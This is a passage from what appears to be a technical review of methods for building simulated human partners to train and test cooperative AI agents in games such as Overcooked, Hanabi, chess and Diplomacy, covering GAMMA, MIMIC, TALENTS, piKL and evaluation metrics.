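$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|,$$

where *X* and *X′* are random players from one group and *Y* and *Y′* are random players from the other. It subtracts the variation within each group from the difference between them. The limited partners were 4.12 from the people and the unlimited programs 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average. Simmons and colleagues caution that with 20 people the order of the two groups is more certain than the distances themselves.

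The delays brought the limited partners closer to the average person but left them much more alike than people are. For example, people held down the main engine for 562 milliseconds on average, the limited partners for 353 and the unlimited programs for 98. The standard deviation was 171 milliseconds among people but only 49 among the limited partners.

Yet when these partners were teamed with trained agents, their scores had a standard deviation of more than 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 for partners made in three other ways. A wide spread of scores is therefore poor evidence that a population of partners covers the range of human play.

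Simmons and colleagues also found that unfamiliar partners can make a test too easy if they are made the same way as the training partners. Agents trained by fictitious co-play, which pairs them with self-play agents saved at different stages of learning, averaged 280.1 with new partners made that way and 232.6 with partners made the other three ways. Part of the drop came from the limited partners, which were difficult for every agent.

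Carroll and colleagues suggested that human models used for training "need not even be accurate" if together they cover the range of human behaviour. That is reasonable for training, where odd partners may make an agent more adaptable. In a test, an inaccurate partner can still reveal a weakness, but it cannot show how often people would encounter that weakness, and an agent may lose points for failing with a partner unlike any real person.

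### Skill, strategy, convention, speed and adaptation

Developers can easily vary a partner's skill by saving copies of an agent as it learns. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* uses early, intermediate and fully trained partners to approximate the range from beginner to expert. But equally skilled people can play very differently. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) analysed 225 Overcooked games between people and agents, 75 for each of three types of capability, and reports that players of the same type still used different strategies and conventions. Ahmad and colleagues varied both skill and style by building 16 partners at different stages of learning, with a training term that pushed their styles apart. They built another 16 in the same way for testing.

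Partners can differ in their strategies for doing the job, such as filling pots and leaving the deliveries to someone else, and in their conventions, which work only if both partners know them. Partners can look varied and still test only one convention, as a small game in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* illustrates. Two players each make a series of left or right choices without seeing the other's. Many combinations lead to one reward, and players who use any of these are compatible with each other. Only one combination leads to a second reward, and players who use it are incompatible with all the rest. Variety helps a test only if it changes the agent's score. A population could contain dozens of different routes to the first reward and never test whether an agent can play with someone who aims for the second.

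A partner's speed matters most in real-time games. In Simmons and colleagues' solo landings, people pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the limited partners and 6.12 for the unlimited programs. An agent tested only with very fast partners may depend on corrections that a person could not make in time.

Adaptation fits the formula less neatly, because V_z assumes that a partner keeps one style. This may be roughly true in chess, where *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) found characteristics that distinguished players even when their games came from different dates, opponents and sessions. *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (2024) sorted people's games as a chef into clusters of similar behaviour and found one person, who had deliberately tried different strategies, whose games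 were spread evenly across the clusters. For players like this, *z* has to describe a game instead of a person.

People also change during a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested for this by switching the partner's policy halfway through. A person who changes in response to the agent is harder to simulate, since the partner's policy must then depend on the history of the game. Testers need both partners that adapt and partners that do not, because if every partner learns to step aside, the test will not expose an agent that never does.

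### Mean, worst case and lower tail

The mean is the right measure of how useful an agent is across the whole population, but it can hide rare failures. If an agent earns 150 points with 98% of partners and nothing with the other 2%, its mean is 147, and few tests would detect a three-point loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* reports that agents handled difficult, hand-designed situations better when their training games started from positions that people had reached. Their average score with the 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen no reason to train agents this way.

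The worst case is the lowest V_z among the partners. It exposes agent A's problem immediately, but the tester has to set a sensible limit on who counts as a partner. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* points out, a partner with complete freedom could stand at the serving area and prevent every delivery. Every agent would then score zero, so the test could not tell them apart. Even with realistic partners, adding more can lower the minimum but never raise it, so worst cases from tests with different numbers of partners are not comparable. A low minimum may also mean only that one partner cannot cook, which a tester can check by training a best response to that partner.

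Choosing by the worst case alone can also favour a poor agent. Suppose a third agent, C, scores 60 with everybody. Its worst score is higher than A's, 60 to 20, although C is far less useful than A to most people.

A lower-tail measure averages the agent's scores with the partners it does worst with, such as the bottom 10% or the bottom half. In the two-direction example, A averages 92 over the bottom half, ahead of C, but 20 over the bottom 10%, behind C. Because the ranking can depend on the fraction, the tester should choose it before seeing the results. The measure is also less useful in a small test. The bottom 5% of 20 partners is a single partner, so the measure is just the worst-case score, while the bottom 5% of 149 partners is about seven.

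Requiring a minimum score with each known playing style is a useful addition to the mean when deciding whether to release an agent. Evaluators could then reject agent A without knowing whether anticlockwise players make up 30% of the population or 3%.

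## Learning one model that reproduces many styles of play

A thorough test may need a hundred or more partners with different styles, and the usual Overcooked records contain too few games to clone each player separately. Researchers have therefore trained single models on all players' games, with an extra input that sets the partner's style. In GAMMA, by Liang and colleagues, this input is a list of numbers learned from the games. In MIMIC, by Trivedi and colleagues, it is a sentence converted into numbers, so a tester can specify a style in words.

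### How GAMMA generates partners

The core of GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation) is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and then reconstruct it. The *encoder* takes the record of a game, τ, and outputs a probability distribution *q*(*z* | τ) over the style variable *z*, which in GAMMA is a list of 16 numbers. The *decoder* takes a value of *z* and everything the player has seen and done so far, and outputs a probability for each possible next action.

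Training adjusts the two networks together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log p(a_t\mid z,h_t)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where *h_t* is the player's history up to step *t*. The sum is the log-probability of the actions that the player really took. It is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, added up over the game instead of averaged. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's output for this game lies from a standard normal distribution, in which every number in *z* has mean 0 and variance 1, and β sets how much that distance costs. (Liang and colleagues print a plus sign before β, apparently by mistake, since it would favour codes far from the normal distribution. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which builds on GAMMA, has the minus sign.)

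For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big).$$

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case *z* carries no information about the game. Moving the mean to 1 and halving the standard deviation raises it to 0.82, which is worthwhile only if the more specific code improves the prediction of the player's actions by at least as much.

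Without the penalty, the encoder could give every game its own precise code, far from the others. A value of *z* drawn at random would then usually fall in a gap where the decoder has had no training. The penalty makes the codes overlap and keeps them close to zero, so a random draw tends to land near codes from real games. If the penalty is too strong, *z* stops carrying information and the decoder goes back to imitating the average player.

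Liang and colleagues raised β gradually during training and, in nearly all their models, aimed for a total divergence of 32, or about two for each number in *z*. They trained on segments of 100 steps. Recording a choice among six actions at every step could take up to 179 on the same scale, so *z* can hold a summary of how someone plays but not a list of their moves.

GAMMA makes a new partner by drawing *z* from the standard normal distribution and keeping it fixed for a game, while the decoder generates the actions. The fixed *z* gives the partner a lasting style, which a clone that responds only to the present situation lacks. Many draws will not match any recorded game. A *z* halfway between the codes of a slow cook and a fast one probably produces a cook of medium speed, but one halfway between the codes of a clockwise and an anticlockwise player may produce a player who keeps changing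 direction. A tester should therefore watch some of the generated games before relying on them.

The records can come from people or programs. For the simulated versions, Liang and colleagues paired members of an existing partner population with one another and recorded 100,000 games. They then trained their agent by reinforcement learning, drawing a new partner from the generator for every game. A tester could draw test partners from the same generator, but they used it only for training, so their results are indirect evidence of its value in a test.

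### Shifting the partners towards people

A generator trained on simulated play will produce many partners that no person resembles. Liang and colleagues correct for this with *human-adaptive sampling*. They encode a small set of human games, *D_h*, and average the codes:

$$\bar z=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in D_h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}[z].$$

New partners then come from a normal distribution centred on this average instead of on zero. The model has already learned to cook from the simulated games, so the human games are needed only to find the region of *z* that corresponds to human play. Liang and colleagues also continue training the model on the human games (fine-tuning).

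Fine-tuning can hurt performance when data are scarce. In an early experiment, Liang and colleagues had only 11 human games for their most complex kitchen. Agents trained with partners from a model in which only the decoder was fine-tuned averaged 104 points with people, but the average fell to 34 when the encoder was fine-tuned too. In Counter Circuit, where they had 37 human records, fine-tuning both networks worked better, averaging 92 points compared with 83 for the decoder alone. They later found that a heavier KL penalty largely solved the problem in the complex kitchen.

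Human-adaptive sampling moves the centre of the distribution but leaves its spread unchanged, so it can represent distinct groups of people poorly. Suppose that one number in *z* stands for direction, and that half the human games have a code near −2 and the other half near +2. Their average is 0, so for this number the human-adaptive distribution is the same as the original one. Fewer than 5% of draws would lie as far out as −2 or +2, and most partners would resemble neither group. A tester could avoid this by picking a recorded human game at random and using its code, but the partners would then stay close to the people in the records.

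### The plot of human play

Liang and colleagues support their claim of better coverage with a plot. They recorded games played by each kind of partner, used the encoder to convert each game into a value of *z*, and plotted the games as points using t-SNE, which places similar items near each other in two dimensions. The single human proxy's games covered only part of the region that human games occupied, while the generative model's games covered much more of it. A model trained on a population of eight simulated agents also filled in space between the agents it had learned from.

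The t-SNE plot is consistent with the earlier finding that Overcooked clones miss some of what people do, but it cannot be used to measure coverage. t-SNE keeps neighbours together without preserving areas or larger distances, so twice the area does not mean twice the variety. The points also come from GAMMA's own encoder, so any human habit the encoder ignores is missing from the plot, including any that the generated partners fail to reproduce.

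### The study with 80 people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The participants played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent in random order and rated each agent afterwards. The study used Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a kitchen the researchers designed with both onions and tomatoes.

Three of the agents had trained with simulated populations, made by fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi respectively. MEP gives agents a bonus for differing from one another, and CoMeDi searches for agents whose conventions are incompatible. A fourth agent had trained with a clone of human play. For each of these four, Liang and colleagues trained a counterpart whose partners came from a GAMMA model fitted to the same data. The ninth agent used human-adaptive sampling.

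| Source of the training partners | Counter Circuit | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter | Multi-strategy Counter, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human records | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human records (human-adaptive) | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

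GAMMA raised the average score in every comparison that used simulated populations. The best-known comparison is with MEP in Multi-strategy Counter, where GAMMA scored 88 points to MEP's 64, a gain of 38%. The gain over MEP in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant (p = .64). With human records alone, GAMMA helped in Counter Circuit, but in the complex kitchen it averaged less than the ordinary clone-trained agent (p = .07). A few dozen human games may be too few to train a generative model that hasn't first learned from simulated games.

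Liang and colleagues write that the human-adaptive agent surpassed "the most competitive baselines" by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in Multi-strategy Counter. By their own averages, its gains over the best agent trained without GAMMA were 20% in Counter Circuit (against a score of 76.2) and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter (against 85.3), and the 9% gain was not statistically significant. The 60% matches its lead over CoMeDi in Counter Circuit, but CoMeDi was not the strongest baseline there.

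In the complex kitchen, the clone-trained agent surprisingly beat all three agents trained directly with simulated populations, the best of which averaged 64.0. It had lost to two of them in Counter Circuit, and earlier research had found simulated populations to be better than human data. A likely reason for the reversal is that a kitchen with two soups offers many more ways to play. Even a crude clone learns which ones people use, while a method without human data has to find them by itself.

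CoMeDi's partners never used tomatoes, and adding GAMMA raised its average in the complex kitchen only from 27 to 35. Liang and colleagues describe the problem as "garbage in, garbage out": drawing new values of *z* can mix the styles in the records but cannot add a strategy that nobody in them used.

The participants' comments suggest why the GAMMA agents scored better. One person started leaving onions on the counter to save time and noticed the agent began doing the same. Others described the ordinary agents as erratic, for example moving onions around for no apparent reason. Liang and colleagues think these agents had ended up in situations their training partners never created.

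These scores show that the generated partners were useful for training. Apart from the plot, Liang and colleagues did not compare the generated partners' play to human play, and a tester would need that comparison.

### Sorting generated partners into types

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents an agent called TALENTS, which adds labels to GAMMA's style space. The researchers cluster the codes of recorded games, using a standard statistic to choose the number of clusters, and treat each cluster as one type of partner. During training, the agent receives its partner's type and learns a response to each type.

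In a real game, the agent has to work out the type. It keeps a weight *w_c* for each of the *K* types and, after every step, compares what that type would have done with what the partner did:

$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,e^{-\eta\ell_c},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Here ℓ_*c* is the negative log-probability that type *c* assigned to the partner's action, η sets how quickly the weights respond, and the updated weights add up to 1. The small share α/*K* keeps every type's weight above zero, so the agent can recover when a partner changes style. A version without this sharing failed to adjust after the researchers switched its partner halfway through a game.

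The researchers had 119 people each play three four-minute rounds, one with TALENTS, one with GAMMA, and one with an agent trained directly with the population. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two, although it had learned from no human games. With simulated partners, it did worse than the directly trained agent in one layout, Forced Coordination, where its generator produced many unskilled partners and training with them earned little reward.

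A tester could use the same clusters to report a separate score for each type of partner. The clusters cover only the types in the original records, and the researchers acknowledge that TALENTS generalises only to partners similar to those it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes two of the researchers behind GAMMA, later trained self-play partners in thousands of generated kitchens instead of learning a model of partners in one kitchen. Their agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some expectation of what the partner will do. The partner's skill level could then be read from the agent's internal representation. The team did not compare the agent with GAMMA, so it is unclear which approach works better with people.

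### How MIMIC uses "inner speech"

GAMMA's *z* has no labels, so a developer who wants to test an agent with a cautious cook has to search for one. For testing before release, Trivedi and colleagues want human surrogates that show the range of human motives and skills and let the designer choose among those motives and skills. They point out that earlier imitation methods either offered no such control or could only be steered toward a stated goal. Their alternative is MIMIC (Modeling Inner Motivations for Imitation and Control).

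The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described inner speech as internalised language that comes between what a person perceives and what they do. Two people in the same situation may act differently because they are telling themselves different things. MIMIC represents this inner speech by a vector *m*, which has much the same role as GAMMA's *z*. The probability of an action is its average over the inner speech that the situation may prompt:

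$$\pi(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{m\mid s}\big[\pi(a\mid s,m)\big].$$

Trivedi and colleagues do not claim that the model thinks as people do.

**Captions.** Nobody recorded what the human players were thinking, so GPT-4o, a model that can process images, writes captions as a substitute. The researchers turn each demonstration into a short animation and give GPT-4o eight animations at a time. They prompt it to imagine being the player and to write only phrases that distinguish the eight behaviours. One caption reads "I alternate between picking a red block and a blue block." CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a common space, converts each caption into the vector *m*. Captioning more than 400 demonstrations cost about $2.

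During a game there is no finished animation to describe, so Trivedi and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, the inner-speech generator, to produce a caption's vector from only the last few images. It also takes a random input, which means the same images can lead to different inner speech.

**The diffusion policy.** A second network chooses the actions. In training, the researchers add random noise ε to a recorded action and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy action *a_k*, the situation, the inner speech and the noise level *k*:

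$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat\epsilon(a_k,s,m,k)-\epsilon\big\|^2.$$

To act, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until an action remains. Different starting noise can lead to different valid actions, which avoids averaging two good steering angles into a bad one. Diffusion policies without inner speech can do this too, and one is the baseline in the experiments.

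MIMIC generates new inner speech only every *W* steps and holds it constant in between. In Cramped Room, the best setting was a first update at step 10 and another every 100 steps. According to Trivedi and colleagues, frequent updates can make behaviour unstable because the model keeps changing its plan, while rare updates leave it less able to correct itself after drifting from the situations in its training data.

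### Measuring variety and closeness to people

The robot experiments use *behavioural entropy* to measure variety. The evaluator sorts completed attempts into *K* kinds of behaviour, such as pushing a box from the inside or the outside, and calculates

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_K p_i,$$

where *p_i* is the share of attempts of kind *i*. The result is 0 if every attempt is of the same kind and 1 if all kinds are equally common. With two kinds, a 90–10 split gives 0.47 and an 85–15 split gives 0.61. A high value does not by itself mean that a model is realistic. If 90% of people push from the outside, a model that does so half the time has the higher entropy and is the worse imitation.

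The *Wasserstein distance* compares two distributions directly:

$$W(P,Q)=\min\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-Y|,$$

where *X* follows *P*, *Y* follows *Q*, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing their values. If the distributions were two piles of sand, it would be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Suppose half of people finish a task in 10 seconds and half in 20, while a simulated person always takes 15. The averages match, but the Wasserstein distance is 5 seconds, because every value has to move by 5.

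### Results with robots

Trivedi and colleagues tested MIMIC on recordings of people controlling a robot arm to align, sort or stack blocks. They searched over settings such as the update interval and reported the settings that gave the highest success rate and those that gave the highest entropy.

| Task | Model | Success | Entropy | Distance from human states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning a box | Diffusion clone | 66% | 0.47 | 0.70 |
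| | MIMIC, best success | 80% | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| | MIMIC, most variety | 72% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Sorting blocks from camera images | Diffusion clone | 80% | 0.36 | – |
| | MIMIC, best success | 84% | 0.37 | – |
| | MIMIC, most variety | 81% | 0.45 | – |
| Stacking two boxes | Diffusion clone | 49% | 0.15 | 9.43 |
| | MIMIC, best success | 61% | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| | MIMIC, most variety | 53% | 0.16 | 13.69 |

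MIMIC improves on the clone in most respects, but no single setting gives both the most success and the most variety. In the aligning task, the two versions of MIMIC differ only in whether the first inner speech arrives at step 50 or step 12. That change raised the entropy from 0.42 to 0.61 and lowered the success rate by eight percentage points. In the stacking task, the setting with the best success rate had half the clone's entropy, while the most varied setting was further from the human demonstrations than the clone was. Some of its variety was therefore probably not humanlike, although the distances are rough because each comes from only five attempts.

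A simulated partner should match the success rate and entropy of the people it represents, so succeeding more often than they do makes it a worse simulation. The table of results does not include either figure for the human demonstrators, so a tester cannot tell from it which setting to choose.

The trade-off may also depend on the underlying policy. When the researchers built MIMIC on a different diffusion model, BESO, one setting in the aligning task raised both success, from 85% to 88%, and entropy, from 0.61 to 0.72.

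One of their experiments casts doubt on the role of language. They replaced the inner speech in the aligning task with either the average of one of eight clusters of demonstrations or a random vector. MIMIC did better than either, and the clusters did worst, but even the random vectors beat the diffusion clone. Some of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on what the captions mean. Perhaps any signal that varies between attempts but stays constant for a while makes a policy stick to one way of doing the task.

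### Asking for a style in words

A designer can steer MIMIC without further training by writing a description of the desired behaviour. The description's CLIP vector replaces the initial inner speech. Trivedi and colleagues tried this in the aligning task with captions from the training demonstrations and with new ones. GPT-4o graded from 1 to 5 how well each caption described the resulting motion, and the average grades were between 3.8 and 4.4.

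These grades are weak evidence of control. GPT-4o also wrote the captions, under instructions to ignore small motions. More importantly, the researchers did not report the grade for a caption paired with the wrong motion. Many of the captions describe similar ways of pushing a box, so a mismatched caption might also have scored close to 4.

The periodic updates can also override the designer's instruction. In one example, the instruction was to rotate the box before aligning it, but by step 49 the training caption closest to the model's inner speech described pushing the box directly, without rotation. Switching off the updates would preserve the instruction, but doing so sometimes lowered the success rate with new captions. A tester who asks for a hesitant partner therefore needs to check that the partner is still hesitant at the end of the game.

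*CollabBench* (2026) also uses words to create variety, with language models as the players. The prompts give each simulated player a low, medium or high level of each of the Big Five personality traits, which allows 243 combinations. Experts checked the rules that translate these traits into ways of playing. This method needs few human records, which the researchers say are too scarce to cover the range of personalities. But without such records it is hard to know whether, say, conscientious people play as the rules assume, or how common each combination should be in a test.

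### MIMIC in Overcooked

Trivedi and colleagues also trained MIMIC on human Overcooked games and had it play with a human proxy for 100 games in each of three layouts.

| Layout | Score, diffusion clone | Score, MIMIC | Distance from human actions, diffusion clone | Distance from human actions, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 115.8 | 151.8 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Coordination Ring | 113.0 | 121.0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
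| Asymmetric Advantages | 215.8 | 227.6 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

When given camera images instead of a list of features, MIMIC scored 108.8 in Cramped Room and the clone scored 73.6. In Coordination Ring, a version of MIMIC that also received inner speech inferred for the other chef raised the score further, to 128.6, and reduced the distance between its actions and human actions to 0.03.

Trivedi and colleagues take these results as support for using MIMIC agents as human surrogates, but the experiment did not test that use. No people took part, and MIMIC was the agent under test, with a clone as its partner. The researchers did not use MIMIC as a partner to test another agent. A high score shows that it cooperates well with the clone, but a faithful surrogate should earn about as much with the clone as people would. If people averaged 120 points in Cramped Room (an invented figure), the ordinary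 diffusion clone would be more realistic than MIMIC.

The distances in the table are Wasserstein distances between the model's actions and those in the human records. In Cramped Room, MIMIC earned 36 more points than the clone but came no closer to human behaviour by this measure. The measure is also lenient because it compares how often each action occurs, not when, so a chef who waited as often as people do but always at the wrong moment could still get a perfect result.

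Trivedi and colleagues report no behavioural entropy for Overcooked, so we can't tell from their scores whether MIMIC reproduced several human styles or a single effective one. In their sample game in Cramped Room, the same caption was closest to the inner speech at all four checks. It described grabbing onions quickly and putting speed before precision. That would be reasonable for one player with a steady style, but the experiment would need to show that other games produce other styles, in roughly the proportions found among people.

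They also compare MIMIC with the "gold standard" of Carroll and colleagues, an estimate of the most any agent could score with the proxy. They put it at 125 to 130 points in Asymmetric Advantages, but even the ordinary diffusion clone scored 215.8 there. The two sets of games cannot have been played under the same conditions, so MIMIC's closeness to the gold standard in Cramped Room means little either.

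### Models of individual players

Chess has enough recorded games to model players individually. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* describes a single model of 47,864 players, trained on 244 million games. The players share a set of small add-on networks, and each player has a style vector of 256 numbers that sets how to mix them. Adding a new player requires learning only a new vector, and 100 games are enough to do this. Given another 100 games by one of 10,000 players added this way, the model could identify the player 88% of the time.

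Testers could use these vectors to create partners on demand. When the researchers blended the vectors of weaker and stronger players in different proportions, the resulting simulated players had intermediate skill. The researchers also found players who scored unusually high on a trait, such as how much danger their moves create for a king, and subtracted the population's average vector from theirs. Adding the difference to the vectors of 2,000 other players strengthened that trait and changed the rest of their style only modestly.

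Recognising a player is easier than reproducing their moves. With the style vectors, the model correctly predicted 59.0% of moves on average, and between 45% and 69% for individual players. A single model of all players predicted 54.4%. Even a good model of one person therefore often predicts the wrong move. In Rocket League, a video game of football with cars, modelling 2,000 players individually raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. Overcooked has far fewer than 100 recorded games per person.

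A simulated partner also has to respond realistically to whoever it is playing with. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this with models of eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen. Each model learned only from games against players outside the group. On withheld games against outside players, each player's own model predicted their moves better than the other seven models did. Hanna then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same eight players.

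The models reproduced these meetings only in part. One method adjusts the choice among the five most likely moves to suit the player. Compared with models that ignored who was playing, it reduced the total variation distance between simulated and real openings from 0.55 to 0.44, but left the distance for wins, draws and losses at 0.16. Another method, which gives the entire network a vector for the player, reduced the distance for results to 0.15 and hardly changed the openings.

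Some of the remaining distance is noise, because each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games. Hanna estimates that samples of this size would produce a distance of about 0.32 for openings even if the better model were exactly right. The data cannot show whether the rest comes from flaws in the individual models or from something particular to each pair. These eight chess players are far from typical, and they play as opponents rather than partners, but the same difficulty arises with a simulated cook. The cook is modeled on records of how a person behaved with other people, while the test depends on how that person would react to an unfamiliar agent.

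## Making cloned partners competent while keeping them human-like

An unfamiliar agent soon leads a simulated partner into situations missing from the human records, where a pure clone is weakest. One bad move creates a position that people rarely reach. The clone was trained on few examples of such positions, so its next move is more likely to be bad too. Even rare mistakes add up over a game. Two-player Hanabi lasts about 66 turns, so with a hypothetical 2% chance of a blunder on each move, 74% of games would contain at least one.

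Cloned partners can play much worse than the people they imitate. Dizdarević and colleagues trained clones on three-player Hanabi games in which people averaged 22.94 points out of 25. When the clones played with their own copies, they lost all three lives, and so scored zero, in 71% of games. None of the recorded human games ended with a score of zero.

A clone's skill also depends on how it picks its moves, even when the training data stays the same. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained a clone on about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website BoardGameArena, where the average score was 15.88. When the clone drew each move at random according to its predicted probabilities, it averaged 8.81 playing with a copy of itself, much worse than the people it was trained on. When it always took the most probable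 move, it averaged 19.72, clearly better than they did. Random draws let in unlikely blunders, while always taking the most probable move filters out individual players' mistakes, along with much of their variety.

Researchers have dealt with this by letting the clone supply the human habits and using search or reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes.

### A penalty for departing from human play

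*KL regularisation* makes a policy choose good moves but charges it for straying from a reference policy, in this case the clone. Let Q(*a*) be the expected final score after move *a*. The policy π maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the clone, and the weight λ sets how much it costs. The best policy under this rule multiplies the clone's probability for each move by a factor that grows with the move's value:

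$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

If λ is very large, the factor is almost the same for every move, so the policy nearly matches the clone. As λ approaches zero, the policy takes the move with the highest value, even if it would look strange to a person.

In this invented Hanabi position, the clone usually gives a conventional hint worth 18 points on average, but it sometimes plays an unsafe card worth only 8. An unusual hint would be worth 19 by the program's estimate, but people hardly ever give it.

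| Weight λ | Conventional hint (18) | Unusual hint (19) | Unsafe play (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the clone) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a weight of 2, the blunder has almost disappeared and the human convention is intact. Blunders disappear first because they lose many points, while different conventions often score about the same. In this example, the unusual hint becomes more likely than the conventional one only when λ falls below 1/ln 16, or about 0.36.

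The fix depends on accurate estimates of Q. If the program overestimates how well a partner will understand the unusual hint, a low weight lets that error produce behaviour no person would recognise.

### Search anchored to a clone

Jacob and colleagues called their version of this method piKL and tested the idea in four games. In chess, they added search to Maia, a family of clones of players at different ratings. This predicted human moves slightly better, raising accuracy from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100 and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those around 1900. Stronger players presumably look further ahead, which a clone that only reacts to the current position cannot imitate well.

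The next game, Diplomacy, involves both cooperation and competition. Seven players fight for control of a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time, so each has to guess what the others will do. The researchers used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk. On each turn, piKL repeatedly simulates all seven players, and each adjusts its choices to the others', subject to the penalty for departing from the clone. One piKL player against six clones won an average share of 21.1% at λ = 0.1, compared with 14.3% if all players were equal, and predicted human orders about as well as the clone. At λ = 0.001 it won 52.7%. The same search with no penalty won 46.5% and predicted human orders less well, so staying fairly close to human play made the agent stronger.

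Hanabi needed a different kind of search because players cannot see their own cards. A neural network predicts which cards the player might hold. For every legal move, the program then plays out many possible games, with the clone making all later moves. It averages the final scores to estimate Q. The weights are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores go up to 25. The table shows results when both players used the search and sampled their moves from the resulting probabilities.

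| Weight λ | Human moves predicted correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.23 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 |
| 10 | Slightly above the clone | 15.23 |
| Infinite (the clone) | 63.6% | 8.81 |

A weight near 0.5 is best for building a strong agent, but 10 looks better for a simulated partner. At 10, the player predicts human moves at least as well as the clone does, and its average score of 15.23 is close to the 15.88 of the people in the records. Comparing averages is a sensible first check, though similar averages do not guarantee a similar spread of good and bad games.

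### Drawing the weight at random to represent different players

A single weight λ gives only one level of play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead drew λ from a probability distribution, with each value representing a type of player. On most turns, their agent assumed that every other player's weight was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. High weights represent people who play much like the clone, and low weights represent people who look harder for the best move. The agent itself played with the lowest weight, 0.0001.

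Two versions of the agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The two versions had average scores of 27% and 26% and came first and third in the ratings. An approximate best response to the plain clone averaged 23%, but each figure had a standard error of four percentage points, which is too large to tell whether Diplodocus was stronger. The tournament also did not test whether the four weights correspond to real differences between players.

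In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to Hanabi. They generated 250,000 games in which each player's weight came from one of four ranges, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10. This took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. They then trained one network on the games, with each player's weight range as an input, so a tester can choose a particular level of play without running the search again.

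The levels were close together. Paired with its own copy, the network averaged 21.81 points at a weight of 10 and 22.66 at a weight of 1, both well above the human average of 15.88. By contrast, in a study by Hu and colleagues, 56 people each played once with an unfamiliar expert, and self-described beginners averaged 9.12 points while self-described experts averaged 23.14. Unfamiliar conventions must account for some of that 14-point gap, and the groups were small (17 beginners and 14 experts), but the gap is still far larger than the network's difference of less than one point.

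The method has trouble representing beginners because lowering λ generally makes the partner better than the clone, and raising it can at most return the partner to the clone's level. Choosing moves at random would produce weaker players, but they wouldn't necessarily make a beginner's mistakes. Changing λ also does little to vary the partners' conventions, since partners at every level start from the same clone.

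Hu and colleagues used these simulated players to train an agent and compared it with a best response to the plain clone. The best response scored 23.19 with the clone but only 16.73 with the 56 people. The new agent averaged 17.18 with people, too small a lead to be conclusive. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents, and the new agent averaged 22.23 while the best response averaged 21.21 (p = .097).

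### Four proxies trained on 147,621 games

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge applies the same principle to testing. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website for Hanabi enthusiasts, and used them to build four human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

The researchers began with behavioural cloning, using recurrent networks that carry a memory of the game from turn to turn and so can take account of a partner's earlier hints. They shuffled the five colours at random during training, since a convention should work the same way in red as in blue. For each clone, they kept the version that scored highest when playing with a copy of itself.

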